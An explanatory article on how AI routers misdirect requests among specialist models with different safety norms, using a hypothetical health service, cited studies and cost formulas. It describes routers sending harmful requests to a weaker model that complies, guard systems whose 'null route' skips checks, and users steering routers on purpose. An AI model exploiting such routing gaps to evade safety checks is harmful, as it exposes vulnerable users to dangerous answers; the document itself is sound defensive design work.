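# Containing the damage when a router sends a request to the wrong aligned specialist

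## Routers, specialists and what counts as a wrong route

Some AI services use several language models and a router, a component that reads each request and decides which model or person handles it. A specialist is a model tuned to the norms that suit one group of users or one kind of request. Norms are rules of conduct that cover what the model will say, refuse or refer elsewhere. A teenager and a pharmacist can therefore ask the same question and get different answers that are both right. Misrouting is sending a request to a specialist whose norms don't fit it, such as sending the teenager's question to the specialist for pharmacists. It can do harm even when every model works as its makers intended.

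### Why a service would keep several sets of norms

The harm an answer does depends partly on who reads it. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much zolpidem, a sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take. A plain figure is harmless to most people but could feed suicidal thoughts in a user with depression. The paper calls a response "user-specifically unsafe" if it is safe for the general population but risky for one group. The researchers gave 18 models a user profile along with an instruction that was harmful only for someone with that profile. The models refused 18.6% of the time on average, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the time. All 18 models are now old, so their scores are no guide to current ones. But the profile was in the prompt, so the test still shows that knowing who is asking doesn't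 protect users unless the model also has norms for using that knowledge.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Safe for Whom?*. They collected answers to health and finance questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with a particular user's circumstances provided. Answers rated 5 ("safe") for the generic user dropped to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not fully close the gap. The numbers depend on one judge model and one rating prompt, without a large check against human raters. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, since it held for highly vulnerable users across all three models and both topics.

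An operator could respond by giving everyone the most cautious rules, but this would make the system less useful to people who don't need the caution. A pharmacist dealing with an overdose, for example, needs dose figures. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists being able to "treat adults like adults" as one benefit of separating out teenagers.

A single shared rule may also make help less specific. *HiRoute* (2026) routes requests among specialised safety prompts. In its sample comparisons, one coarse shared prompt tended to produce a generic refusal, while the routed prompts also refused but then pointed the user to specific protective steps. *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (2026) compares separately tuned adapters (small sets of added weights) with one adapter tuned on the pooled data. The routed adapters were less harmful in all 24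 comparisons, although on one corpus the variation between training runs was too large to rank the methods. Both results favour specialisation, but neither involves specialists with different norms, so they can't show what happens when a request reaches the wrong one.

Companies already divide their users this way. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a version for verified US clinicians that gives cited answers from the medical literature. For teenagers, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) calls for extra care over self-harm, encouragement towards offline support, and emergency contacts when the risk is imminent. Character.AI, a site for conversations with customisable characters, introduced separate language models for teens and adults, CBS News reported in December 2024. Less than a year later, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s,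 according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the US nonprofit Common Sense Media in October 2026, describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features that switch on for accounts of known or suspected teenagers. The product is not a separate model, but that matters little for misrouting. Whether norms sit in separate weights or separate settings, some mechanism has to choose which set the user gets.

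### How a request passes through a router

*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, describes one common way to route requests. The operator writes example requests for each intent the service should recognise and stores them as embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. The router embeds each incoming request the same way, retrieves the most similar examples, and passes them to a classifier, also a language model, which assigns an intent. The intent determines how the request is handled. For instance, a request that signals a risk of self-harm can activate an instruction that informs the answering model of the risk. In a service with specialists, the same label would determine which model answers.

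A router can use more than the wording of a request. ChatGPT also sorts whole accounts by estimated age, using signals that include the topics a user talks about, the times of day they are active and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that users go into the teen version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18.

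A different mechanism sorts messages. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, whichever model the user had picked. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the developer Simon Willison (2025) that this happens message by message and that each switch is temporary. One request can therefore depend on two sorting decisions, one about the person and one about the message, and either can be wrong.

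### Routing to save money, and routing inside a network

Most research on routers is about resources. *Doing More with Less* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as choosing, for a query q, the model M with the highest score s(q, M) among those whose cost C(q, M) is within a budget B. A variant maximises s(q, M) − λC(q, M), where the weight λ sets how much quality the operator will give up for a cheaper answer. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys systems including RouteLLM, which estimates the probability that an expensive strong model would beat a cheap weak one on a given query.

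A mistake in that setting usually means an unnecessary bill or a worse answer, and an operator with enough money can often avoid the problem by sending everything to the strong model. Specialists offer no such fallback. The clinician specialist is not a better version of the teen specialist, so the operator still has to choose between them, however much it can spend. The score s(q, M) also leaves out who is asking. The zolpidem question is the same q whoever types it, but the right M depends on the person.

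"Routing" can also refer to a process inside a mixture-of-experts model, where a small gating layer selects which few of many subnetworks, called experts, process each token (a word or piece of a word). Varangot-Reille and colleagues explain that these experts are trained together with the gate and the pool stays fixed after training, whereas an external router chooses among independent systems that an operator can add or remove. The experts inside a model also have no audience or rules of conduct. Findings about gating therefore apply only loosely to misrouting between specialists.

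*Modular Pluralism* (Feng et al., 2024) is an early design that gives its models different outlooks. It pairs one large language model with six small community models, tuned on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each community model comments on the user's question. Depending on the aim, the large model can summarise all the comments, build its answer on the one that best reflects a value or group the user has named, or answer once per comment. In the last case, the system averages the results, weighted by each community's share of the population. Picking one comment is the closest of the three to routing, though the large model receives all six comments before it picks and still writes the answer itself.

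Feng and colleagues also tested a stricter baseline, which they called mixture-of-experts even though it chooses between whole models. It sent each query to the single community model that seemed to fit best, and the large model received only that model's comment. The task was to judge whether a value supports or opposes an action. The aligned ChatGPT scored 84.0% on its own, 69.0% with the baseline, and 85.5% when it could choose among all the comments. The baseline helped the weaker Llama 2 13B, raising its score from 34.3% to 54.7%. Committing early to one specialist can evidently leave a capable model worse off than having no specialist. The scores don't show whether bad picks or unhelpful comments were to blame, and findings about differing political outlooks may not carry over to medical emergencies.

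### The health-information service

A hypothetical health-information service has four specialists and a conservative default, which is the model or policy that answers when the router's confidence is too low to choose a specialist. Under its norms, the service might give these answers to the question "How much paracetamol is dangerous?"

| Destination | Intended user | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adult specialist | Adults with everyday questions | The limit on the packet, a warning about liver damage, and advice to seek help at once after taking too much |
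| Teen specialist | Users aged 13 to 17 | Safe-use advice, no toxic dose, and a suggestion to check with a parent or pharmacist |
| Clinician specialist | Verified professionals | The toxic threshold and treatment guidance, with sources |
| Crisis specialist | Anyone in acute distress | No figures; a question about whether the person is safe or has taken anything, and emergency contacts |
| Conservative default | Anyone the router can't place | Safe-use advice, no toxic dose, and emergency contacts |

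A distressed sixteen-year-old types the question. Because it is short and sounds technical, the router sends it to the clinician specialist, which answers as it would a doctor. The answer is accurate and well sourced, and a reviewer who checked it against the clinician specialist's norms would pass it. But the teenager now has the one figure that the crisis specialist would have withheld, and nobody has asked whether they are safe.

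The fault is that clinician norms assume a trained reader who is treating someone else and will check the answer before acting on it. OpenAI says explicitly that clinicians using its clinician product remain responsible for every care decision and should verify information independently. These conditions make the answers safer when the reader is a doctor, but the teenager has no clinician to meet them. So it makes sense to call a specialist aligned only with respect to a particular audience. A team can test four specialists, each with its intended audience, find no problems, and still have an unsafe service, because no test paired the clinician specialist with a teenager.

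### Permissive errors, strict errors and not choosing

The teenager's case is permissive misrouting, in which a request goes to a specialist that allows more than the request warrants. In strict misrouting, the specialist allows too little, as when a hospital pharmacist with an overdose patient on the ward is routed to the teen specialist and told to check with a pharmacist.

Both errors occur in deployed services. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and found that ChatGPT never moved them to its teen version over many days, even after the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. OpenAI concedes that its age prediction is imperfect, and an adult mistakenly placed in the teen version can leave it by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company.

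Specialists can't always be ranked from strict to permissive. The crisis specialist gives out less information about doses than the adult specialist, but it goes further in asking about suicide. An adult in crisis who reaches the adult specialist is therefore given dose figures too freely and asked too little about suicide. Whether an error is permissive or strict depends on what is at stake in the request.

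A router can also abstain or defer instead of picking a specialist. When it abstains, it either refuses the request or asks the user a clarifying question, such as "Is this about a patient, or about you?" When it defers, it passes the request to another decision-maker, either the conservative default or a person. OpenAI's announced policy of giving users the under-18 experience when it is unsure of their age is an example of deferring.

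### Expected damage

Counting errors is a poor way to judge such a service. Suppose two routers each handle 1,000 requests and misplace ten. One sends ten pharmacists to the teen specialist. The other sends ten distressed teenagers to the clinician specialist. Both are right 99% of the time, and nobody would call them equally safe. What separates them is the expected damage per request:

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ × rᵢⱼ × cᵢⱼ

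Here pᵢ is the share of requests of kind i, rᵢⱼ is the chance that a request of kind i goes to specialist j, and cᵢⱼ is how bad that pairing is. The conservative default, a clarifying question, a refusal and a human reviewer also count as values of j, since each has its own drawbacks. Kempermann and colleagues had their judge model apply likelihood-times-severity reasoning to single answers, and the sum extends that reasoning to the whole service.

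There will usually be more kinds of request than specialists. For example, a request from a distressed teenager fits both the teen and crisis categories, but it needs its own entry in the sum because the teen specialist may serve a calm teenager well and a distressed one badly. Correct pairings can also cause harm, since the right specialist can still give a bad answer. These harms are hard to estimate, especially for rare pairings that do severe harm.

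The formula also gives a baseline, the expected damage if the operator sends everyone to the conservative default. D then simplifies to Σᵢ pᵢ × cᵢ,default. The teenager gets no toxic dose, but every pharmacist goes without a usable answer. If a router's expected damage is higher than this baseline, the service does more harm than it would with no specialists.

An operator has little control over who sends requests, so pᵢ is mostly fixed, but there are three ways to reduce D. The operator can lower rᵢⱼ for the bad pairings by using better signals and a better classifier. When the right route is unclear, the router can avoid the specialists where a mistake would do the most harm and instead send the request to the default, pass it to a person or ask the user a question. The operator can also lower cᵢⱼ, the harm each error does, for example with a common floor, a minimum set of rules that every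 specialist keeps whatever else its makers tuned it for. Such a floor might forbid even the clinician specialist to state a toxic dose to an account without a verified licence until it has asked who the patient is. A teenager misrouted to that specialist would then get a question before any number.

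## How requests reach the wrong specialist

A request can reach the wrong specialist because the router misclassifies it, because the router never receives the fact that determines the right choice, or because the router isn't running. These faults need different fixes, and the operator usually has to use the logs to tell them apart. There are at least seven such failure modes, and some leave much clearer traces than others.

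A useful log has one record for each routing decision. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026) describes a documentation assistant for the ATLAS particle-physics experiment at CERN. For each query, its router stores the intent it chose, the model and prompt version it used, and a confidence score. A service with specialists also needs to log the scores of the routes it didn't choose, the account signals available at the time, and an identifier for the conversation.

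Operators should count errors separately for each route. *Runtime Burden Allocation for Structured LLM Routing in Agentic Expert Systems* (2026) compared several router set-ups and found that accuracy fell most on specialist routes and mostly held up on general chat. If general chat supplies most of the traffic, overall accuracy can stay high while the clinician route is failing.

### Topic mistaken for need

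The distressed sixteen-year-old who reached the clinician specialist is an example of this failure. A question about toxic doses has the same topic as many questions clinicians ask, so a router that compares meanings sends it to the clinician specialist, even though the teenager needs a different kind of help.

Single models make a similar mistake. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports on an evaluation by Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Most models were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent. The evaluation didn't involve routers, but if a router filed the same request under "writing help", the crisis specialist would never receive it.

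*How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tests whether routers respond to the difficulty of a request or only to its category. Its DSC benchmark (for "diverse, simple, and categorized") covers coding, mathematics, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions, private information and harmful requests. Many of the prompts are deliberately easy enough for a weak model to answer as well as a strong one, so a router that responded to difficulty would send them to the weak model.

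The researchers tested three open-source routers and two commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock platform. The open-source routers were all trained on comparisons of two models' answers, in which people or a judge model had picked the answer they preferred. The table gives the percentage of prompts each router sent to the stronger of its two models.

| Router | Simple code | Simple maths | Writing | Harmful requests |
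|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open) | 100 | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| BERT classifier (open) | 100 | 98 | 45 | 8 |
| Llama 3 classifier (open) | 92 | 100 | 55 | 48 |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32 | 70 | 75 | 69.3 |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30 | 64 | 70 | 10 |
| Random choice | 57 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

The open routers sent almost all the easy code and maths to the strong model, while the commercial routers sent a smaller share of the simple code there. Whole categories also moved together. When Kassem and colleagues raised the score a query needed to reach the strong model from 0.6 to 0.8, the share of maths questions going there fell from 100% to 0%.

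More worryingly, three of the five routers sent at least 90% of harmful requests to the weaker model. In the tests of open routers, that model was Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o refused all of them when they arrived as plain text. The matrix-factorisation router sent 48 harmful requests to Mistral, and 45 of them closely resembled examples in the router's training data, so it may have learned to route them that way from those examples.

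These models are old and differ mainly in capability, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current service with specialists. But sending a harmful request to the model that refuses less is effectively permissive misrouting. It happened here because the routers' training rewarded good answers at low cost and did not account for which model would refuse.

Routers can avoid some of these errors by using the task description instead of relying on surface flags. *OrchestraBench* (2026) includes a 26-case routing test in which a router that matched surface flags got every ordinary case right but failed all ten cases where the flags and the real intent differed. A simple classifier based on word frequencies got all ten right when given the task description, as did a language model. Ten cases are a small sample, however, and the description was enough to reveal the intent in each of them.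 A request such as "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" reveals much less about why the user is asking.

This failure looks like a success in the logs because the router's confidence is high and a reviewer would accept the topic label. Evidence of the mistake is usually elsewhere in the record. For example, the request may have gone to a specialist for clinicians although the account has no verified licence, or the user's next message may begin "No, it's for me". Users can also deliberately steer a router to the wrong specialist.

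### Why better routers make the same mistakes

A more sophisticated router may not help much. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On average, 0.22 percentage points separated the top five methods. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, a hypothetical router that knows in advance which models will answer each query correctly. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar past queries and picks the model that did best on them, finished in the top two on every benchmark.

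According to the paper, routers learn which models are good overall, but little about which model will get a particular query right. On hard queries, defined as those that only a few models in the pool answer correctly, the routers kept picking the models they usually chose at almost the same rates, even though the correct answers were spread more evenly across the pool. Hard queries made up between 8.5% and 43.2% of each benchmark but accounted for 53.3% to 80.7% of the gap to the oracle. Some of that is to be expected, since any rough rule does worse when fewer choices are right, so the nearly unchanged selection rates are better evidence for the paper's explanation.

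More training helped only a little. Lu and colleagues expanded one training set from about 23,000 queries to 302,371, used a larger text encoder and tuned eight routers end to end. The routers' accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 points but remained 13.27 points below the oracle's.

Sorting requests by broad task type may capture most of the benefit of routing on tasks like those in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026). Lee ran 14 models on 294 questions and found 29 that the best single model missed but another model answered correctly. A fixed table that assigned one model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of the 29. Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Repeating the identical experiment changed 5.37% of the individual results.

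Both studies measure correctness rather than adherence to norms. The clinician specialist's answer to the teenager is correct, so training a router on correctness would not teach it to send the question elsewhere. If the same tendency carries over, a router will learn who usually asks about toxic doses and route every such question as if that person had asked it. That would work for most users but fail the distressed minority, who have the most to lose. This prediction is a plausible extension of the plateau finding, but neither study tested it.

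### Decisive context missing from the message

Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need information beyond the query to improve further, such as the start of a model's attempted answer. When specialists have different norms, the router more often lacks information about who is asking or what they said earlier.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, give the example of a user who describes COVID symptoms and then asks, "what should I eat?" Read alone, it is an ordinary question about food. To find out how common such messages are, the researchers removed the earlier turns and had a judge model score whether the answers got worse. Scores fell by at least three points on a ten-point scale for 58.7% of turns in one collection of real chatbot conversations and 54.2% in another. Both samples left out single-turn conversations, so the share across all traffic would be lower.

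In the health service, a user might mention being fifteen, talk about exams for a while and then ask, "What's the most I can take in a day?" A router that reads only the last message picks the adult specialist.

Giving the router the whole conversation creates a different problem, which Xue and colleagues call context overshadowing. A nurse might spend twenty messages on ward protocols and then write, "I can't do this any more." The earlier messages can outweigh the last one, so that the router keeps the conversation with the clinician specialist. Retrieving only the most similar earlier messages isn't reliable either, since the question about food shares few words with the discussion of COVID.

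Sometimes the fact that determines the right specialist is outside the conversation. *EAIR* (2026), a study of systems in which several AI agents divide up a company's work, gave a router a contract with a clause on where data may be stored. The clause broke company policy, but only the legal agent had access to that policy. In 149 of 240 runs, the router gave the contract to a different agent. The agents differed in knowledge rather than norms, but a router has the same problem when the only evidence of a user's age is in an account record it can't read.

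An operator can't tell from a single log record what context the router was missing. The operator can replay the request with the earlier messages and account details restored. If the route changes, missing context was probably the cause. Another clue is that the same short question goes to the same specialist from accounts of very different ages.

### Two sets of norms applying at once

A request can belong to more than one group. Suppose a pharmacist with a verified licence takes an overdose and asks the health service for the toxic threshold. Crisis norms forbid giving the figure, even though a clinician could normally have it. The licence points strongly to the clinician specialist, so a router that must return a single label is likely to choose that one and discard the evidence of a crisis.

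Such overlaps are common in at least one safety dataset. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) gathered 32,460 examples from nine existing collections and relabelled them under 15 categories of unsafe content. Of the unsafe examples, 35.17% fell into two or more categories. The examples came from safety datasets rather than a random sample of users, so overlaps could be far less common in real traffic. A message that breaks two content rules also doesn't necessarily need two specialists.

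Their own system sends a message to several guards, small models that each look for one group of dangers, and combines their findings. This works because each guard's findings can be added to one list, but specialists' answers are harder to combine. If one specialist gives the toxic dose and another withholds it, showing the user both replies reveals the dose.

When norms overlap, the top two routes often have similar scores, and a conversation may switch between specialists as the user's wording changes. Similar scores can also mean that the request is unfamiliar. A reviewer has to read the message to tell these cases apart, which isn't possible if the log keeps only the winning label.

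### No suitable specialist

*RACER* (2026) defines a query x as misrouted when the router picks a model m̂(x) that is not in G(x), the set of models in the pool that can answer x correctly. For a service with specialists, G(x) would be the set of models whose norms fit the request.

G(x) can be empty, in which case every choice is wrong, but a router that always takes the highest score will still choose a specialist. Suppose someone whose cat has swallowed a paracetamol tablet asks the health service how much is dangerous. None of the four specialists has norms for animals. The router will most likely pick the adult specialist, which gives the limit for people printed on the packet.

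The conservative default exists for requests like this one, but the router has to detect them. To make that possible, Egan and colleagues gave their router an explicit class for out-of-scope or unclear queries. Queries in this class receive a short explanation of what the assistant covers or a request for clarification. Without such a class, the confidence score may not help. If a router divides 100% among four specialists, one can receive a high share merely because the other three fit even worse.

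The router's logged confidence is a poor sign of whether any specialist fits a request. In a router that compares embeddings, the distance between the request and the nearest stored example is a better sign, because it will often be large when no specialist fits. Unsuitable requests may also collect on one route over time. If users there keep rephrasing the same question, the service may be missing a specialist.

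### Risk that builds over a conversation

In some conversations, no single message shows that the user needs a different specialist. A user of the health service might begin with trouble sleeping, mention a few days later that nobody has called, ask which medicines are safe to keep at home, and finally ask how much paracetamol is dangerous. Each message could seem routine on its own. A router that scores them one at a time may never give a score high enough to bring in the crisis specialist, though a person reading all four would probably be worried.

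Long conversations are harder for routers that read only the current message. Xue and colleagues compared one such router with their own design, which uses a running summary of the whole conversation alongside its most recent turns. The single-message router's best achievable answer quality fell from 0.96 in two-turn conversations to 0.90 in those with eight or more turns, while their router's rose from 0.94 to 0.97. These results show that a router loses useful information when it considers each message in isolation. The scores measure only answer quality, so they don't show whether a running summary would help a router detect growing distress.

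Early routing decisions also affect later ones, because each reply influences what the user says next. If the adult specialist answers the question about medicines with a list, the next message may be a practical follow-up question. The crisis specialist might have asked why the user wanted to know, and the user's answer could have changed where the router sent the conversation next.

Each log record in such a conversation may look acceptable on its own. A reviewer can see the pattern only by reading the records in order, with the distress scores rising slowly but staying below the level that triggers a change, so the log needs a conversation identifier. One possible remedy is to re-score the whole conversation at intervals.

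### A route that skips inspection

Checking every message with every guard is slow and produces false alarms, so a service may let apparently harmless messages through unchecked. RouteGuard, a system built by Mo and colleagues, has a router that can send a message to one, several or none of its five guards. The guards cover AI agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm (including self-harm), non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. If the router chooses no guard, which is called the "null route", the system labels the message safe.

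Choosing the wrong guard can have the same result. The researchers trained each guard to return "none" when a message contained no danger in that guard's field, even if it contained a danger from another field. So if a message about self-harm goes only to the cybersecurity guard, that guard correctly returns "none", and the system labels the message safe.

The choice of router therefore matters a great deal. With the largest version of the RouteGuard router, the system told safe from unsafe messages with 89.19% accuracy. With a nearest-neighbour router and the same five guards, accuracy fell to 71.33%, almost 18 points below the 89.17% scored by the best single guard, which was trained on all the categories and used without a router. RouteGuard barely improved on that single guard at this task, but it had a small advantage in naming the type of danger.

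Accuracy reflects false alarms as well as misses, and the published scores don't separate dangerous messages lost through the null route from those sent to the wrong guard. The guards also label messages rather than answering them. The comparison shows how much bad routing can harm good specialists, but not how often requests are misrouted between sets of norms.

Suppose the health service gives "routine medication questions" a fast route with no crisis check. A user asks, "Can I take all my evening tablets at once?" The user may be asking about timing or may be considering an overdose, and nothing on that route checks for the second possibility.

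If a log records "safe" both when a guard found nothing and when no guard ran, an operator can't tell which messages went unchecked. Separate entries for "checked, nothing found" and "not checked" would let reviewers sample the unchecked messages and estimate how many are dangerous.

### A router that crashes

A router can also time out or return output that the rest of the system can't read. The system fails open if it then lets requests continue without the router's check, and fails closed if it blocks them or sends them to a restricted route.

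Egan and colleagues designed chATLAS to fail open. If the routing call returns an error, the query goes through the normal search and answer process, so that the service stays available. There is a good case for this. If chATLAS failed closed, every router fault would take the whole assistant offline. Users must log in as members of the ATLAS collaboration, and the assistant searches technical documents. Its default class is an ordinary physics question, so most queries that skip the router would probably have taken the same path anyway. A typical bad result might be an off-topic answer, or a guess from an old document about who holds a post when the router would have pointed to the official database.

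The call that sorts requests also screens out dangerous ones, so if it crashes, the request skips both steps. Whether a dangerous request gets answered then depends on whether the answering model refuses it. If unusual messages cause more crashes than ordinary ones, the requests that skip the check will be more unusual than average, and possibly riskier.

An operator can compare failing open with failing closed by computing the damage sum for each over the requests that arrive when the router fails. Let qᵢ be the share of those requests that are of kind i. Failing open to model m causes average damage of Σᵢ qᵢ × cᵢₘ per request, and failing closed to the conservative default causes Σᵢ qᵢ × cᵢ,default. Failing open is better only if the first sum is smaller. Using the overall traffic shares pᵢ instead of qᵢ would give the wrong result if some kinds of request crash the router more often than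 others.

For chATLAS the first sum may well be smaller. The health service is different because none of its specialists is a neutral fallback. If its software passes failed requests to the first model on a list, and that model is the clinician specialist, the distressed teenager will be told the toxic dose after a timeout. Failing closed would avoid this, but during an outage every pharmacist would lose access to overdose figures at once, possibly with a patient waiting. A health service should probably still fail closed, but it should give clinicians another way to get urgent information.

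Crashes are the easiest of these failures to find if a separate component writes the log, because a router that keeps its own log may record nothing when it crashes. The operator should therefore compare the number of answers sent with the number of routing decisions logged, since any answer without a matching decision went out unrouted.

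## Putting a cost on each kind of error

The damage sum includes a cost, cᵢⱼ, for every pairing of a kind of request with a destination. Logs are a poor source for these costs because they contain few examples of the rare pairings and seldom record what happened to the user afterwards. An operator can instead estimate the costs by sending requests to the wrong specialist on purpose, in a test where no real user reads the answers.

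### Building the cost matrix

The operator collects requests of every kind the service receives, including mixed ones such as those from distressed teenagers, and sends each to every specialist and to the conservative default. Graders then score each answer under the norms that suit the request, whichever specialist wrote it, and ideally without knowing which one did. They would mark the clinician specialist's reply to the distressed sixteen-year-old by crisis norms, under which stating a toxic dose is a serious failure. The operator should also send each request several times, because a model's answers vary.

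Every answer gets two scores. One is for harm to the user or anyone else. The other is for lost usefulness, meaning help that the right specialist would have given and this one didn't. A pharmacist who reaches the teen specialist loses nearly all the usefulness, and if an overdose patient is waiting, there may be harm as well. The operator can combine the scores afterwards:

cᵢⱼ = harmᵢⱼ + w × lost usefulnessᵢⱼ

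The weight w sets how much a unit of lost usefulness counts relative to a unit of harm. A grader who gives a single overall mark has already chosen a value for w, and changing it means grading everything again.

With separate scores, an operator can sometimes compare two systems without choosing w. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports a "Pareto improvement" in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. The term means that at least one measure improved and neither got worse, so the change is an improvement for any value of w.

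The harm score should include the chance that a reader comes to harm after such an answer, since most people who read about a toxic dose will not act on it. It should exclude the chance of the misrouting itself, because the damage sum already multiplies by pᵢ and rᵢⱼ. A grader who lowers the score because the misrouting is unlikely counts its rarity twice.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) uses part of this procedure. Before testing, three child and adolescent psychiatrists marked 201 of 390 mental-health prompts as needing a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. The testers could then count missed and needless referrals separately. ChatGPT for Teens offered no resource in 26% of its responses to the 201 prompts. It offered one for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed it.

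The results also show that a single score can hide opposite changes. Between the tests before and after the teen version's launch, the share of responses to the 201 prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. An average of the two would barely have moved. The underlying model may also have changed between the tests, so the differences can't all be attributed to the launch. The institute did not measure how often its graders agreed.

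These tests cover only a few cells of a full matrix, because the prompts weren't sent to specialists with other norms. But they are a reason not to enter zero for a distressed teenager who reaches the teen specialist.

### Ten errors that outweigh 194

The health service can start with a matrix of two kinds of request and three destinations. The costs below are invented. Giving an ordinary user the default's cautious answer costs one unit. To keep the arithmetic simple, correct pairings cost nothing.

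| Request | Adult specialist | Conservative default | Crisis specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Crisis | 100 | 6 | 0 |

The default costs 6 in a crisis because it withholds the toxic dose and gives emergency contacts, but doesn't ask whether the person is safe. An ordinary user who reaches the crisis specialist gets no figures and an unexpected question about suicide. That is mostly a nuisance, although the Youth AI Safety Institute warns that teenagers who see many needless referrals may stop reading them before one matters.

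Suppose 10,000 requests arrive, of which 50 are crises and 9,700 are ordinary. The other 250 come from clinicians and calm teenagers, and this example leaves them out. The router sends 20% of the crises to the adult specialist and 2% of the ordinary requests to the crisis specialist.

| Error | Number | Cost each | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis sent to adult specialist | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary request sent to crisis specialist | 194 | 4 | 776 |

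The ten missed crises make up about 5% of the errors but cause 56% of the damage. An engineer who worked through the errors in order of frequency would start with ones that do less damage.

Even when missed crises carry a high cost, catching more of them can raise the total cost. If a new setting halved the missed crises but doubled the needless crisis replies, the total would rise from 1,776 to 2,052. Sending all 9,750 requests to the conservative default would raise it to 10,000. Sending them all to the adult specialist would raise it only to 5,000 because crises are so rare, so the default is useful only if the router can pick out the requests that need it.

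### Chow's rule

The classic answer to when a classifier should decline to choose dates from 1970 and is known as Chow's rule. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it for a setting where a right choice costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and declining costs c. If the most likely class has probability m, choosing it costs 1 − m on average. Declining is therefore at least as good when

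m ≤ 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the classifier should choose only when it is more than 80% sure. Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume that c is below 0.5, so declining is better whenever the classifier is less than 50% sure.

The cost of declining can differ between requests. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* gives a version of the rule that replaces c with c(x), the cost for case x. In the health service, a cautious answer is much worse for a pharmacist with a patient waiting than for someone who is just curious, so the router should be more willing to choose a specialist for the pharmacist.

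But c(x) changes only the cost of declining. Every wrong choice still costs 1, whether a suicidal user gets dose figures or a calm one gets an awkward question. An operator who applied the simple rule with c = 0.2 would let the adult specialist answer any message the router rated 98% likely to be ordinary.

### The rule when errors cost different amounts

Let p be the chance that a request is a crisis, and suppose the only alternative is that it is ordinary. The matrix gives the expected cost of each destination:

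- Adult specialist: 100p
- Conservative default: 1 × (1 − p) + 6p = 1 + 5p
- Crisis specialist: 4(1 − p)

The router should pick the option with the smallest expected cost. The adult specialist and the default have equal expected costs when 100p = 1 + 5p, which gives p = 1/95, or about 1.05%. The default and the crisis specialist have equal expected costs when 1 + 5p = 4(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3. The default is best between those two points.

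A router that is 98% sure a request is ordinary has p = 2%. The average cost is then 2 for the adult specialist, 3.92 for the crisis specialist and only 1.1 for the default, so the router should choose the default. Moving one crisis from the adult specialist to the default saves 94 units, and moving one ordinary request adds 1 unit. The lower limit therefore means that the operator can accept up to 94 cautious answers to ordinary users for each crisis the default catches.

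About 0.5% of the requests in the example are crises, which is below the 1.05% limit, so the router should use the adult specialist when it has no other information. Holding back is worthwhile only when a message looks at least about twice as likely as average to be a crisis.

Without a default, the router would have to choose between the two specialists, and it should pick the crisis specialist whenever 100p > 4(1 − p), which means p above 1/26, or about 3.8%. This is the standard rule for unequal error costs. Charoenphakdee and colleagues write it as choosing the positive class when its probability exceeds α, the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Here α is 4/104. Adding the default lets the service act on weaker signs of a crisis without asking so many calm users about suicide. A human reviewer would be another option, with its own cost.

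The calculation depends on p being accurate, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that such probabilities are hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks. Their method avoids estimating them. With c = 0.2, for example, once a probability is known to be above 80%, its exact value doesn't matter. They prove that, for two classes, two yes-or-no classifiers trained with different error costs can reproduce Chow's rule. In the health service, one classifier would likewise test whether p is above 1/95 and another whether it is above 1/3. Those classifiers can still be wrong, particularly at 1/95, where training examples of crises are scarce.

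### How far the answer moves

Since the costs are invented, it matters whether different ones would change the decision. For any such matrix, let M be the cost of a missed crisis, F the cost of sending an ordinary request to the crisis specialist, and d₀ and d₁ the costs of the default for an ordinary request and a crisis. The default is best between

p = d₀ / (M − d₁ + d₀) and p = (F − d₀) / (F − d₀ + d₁)

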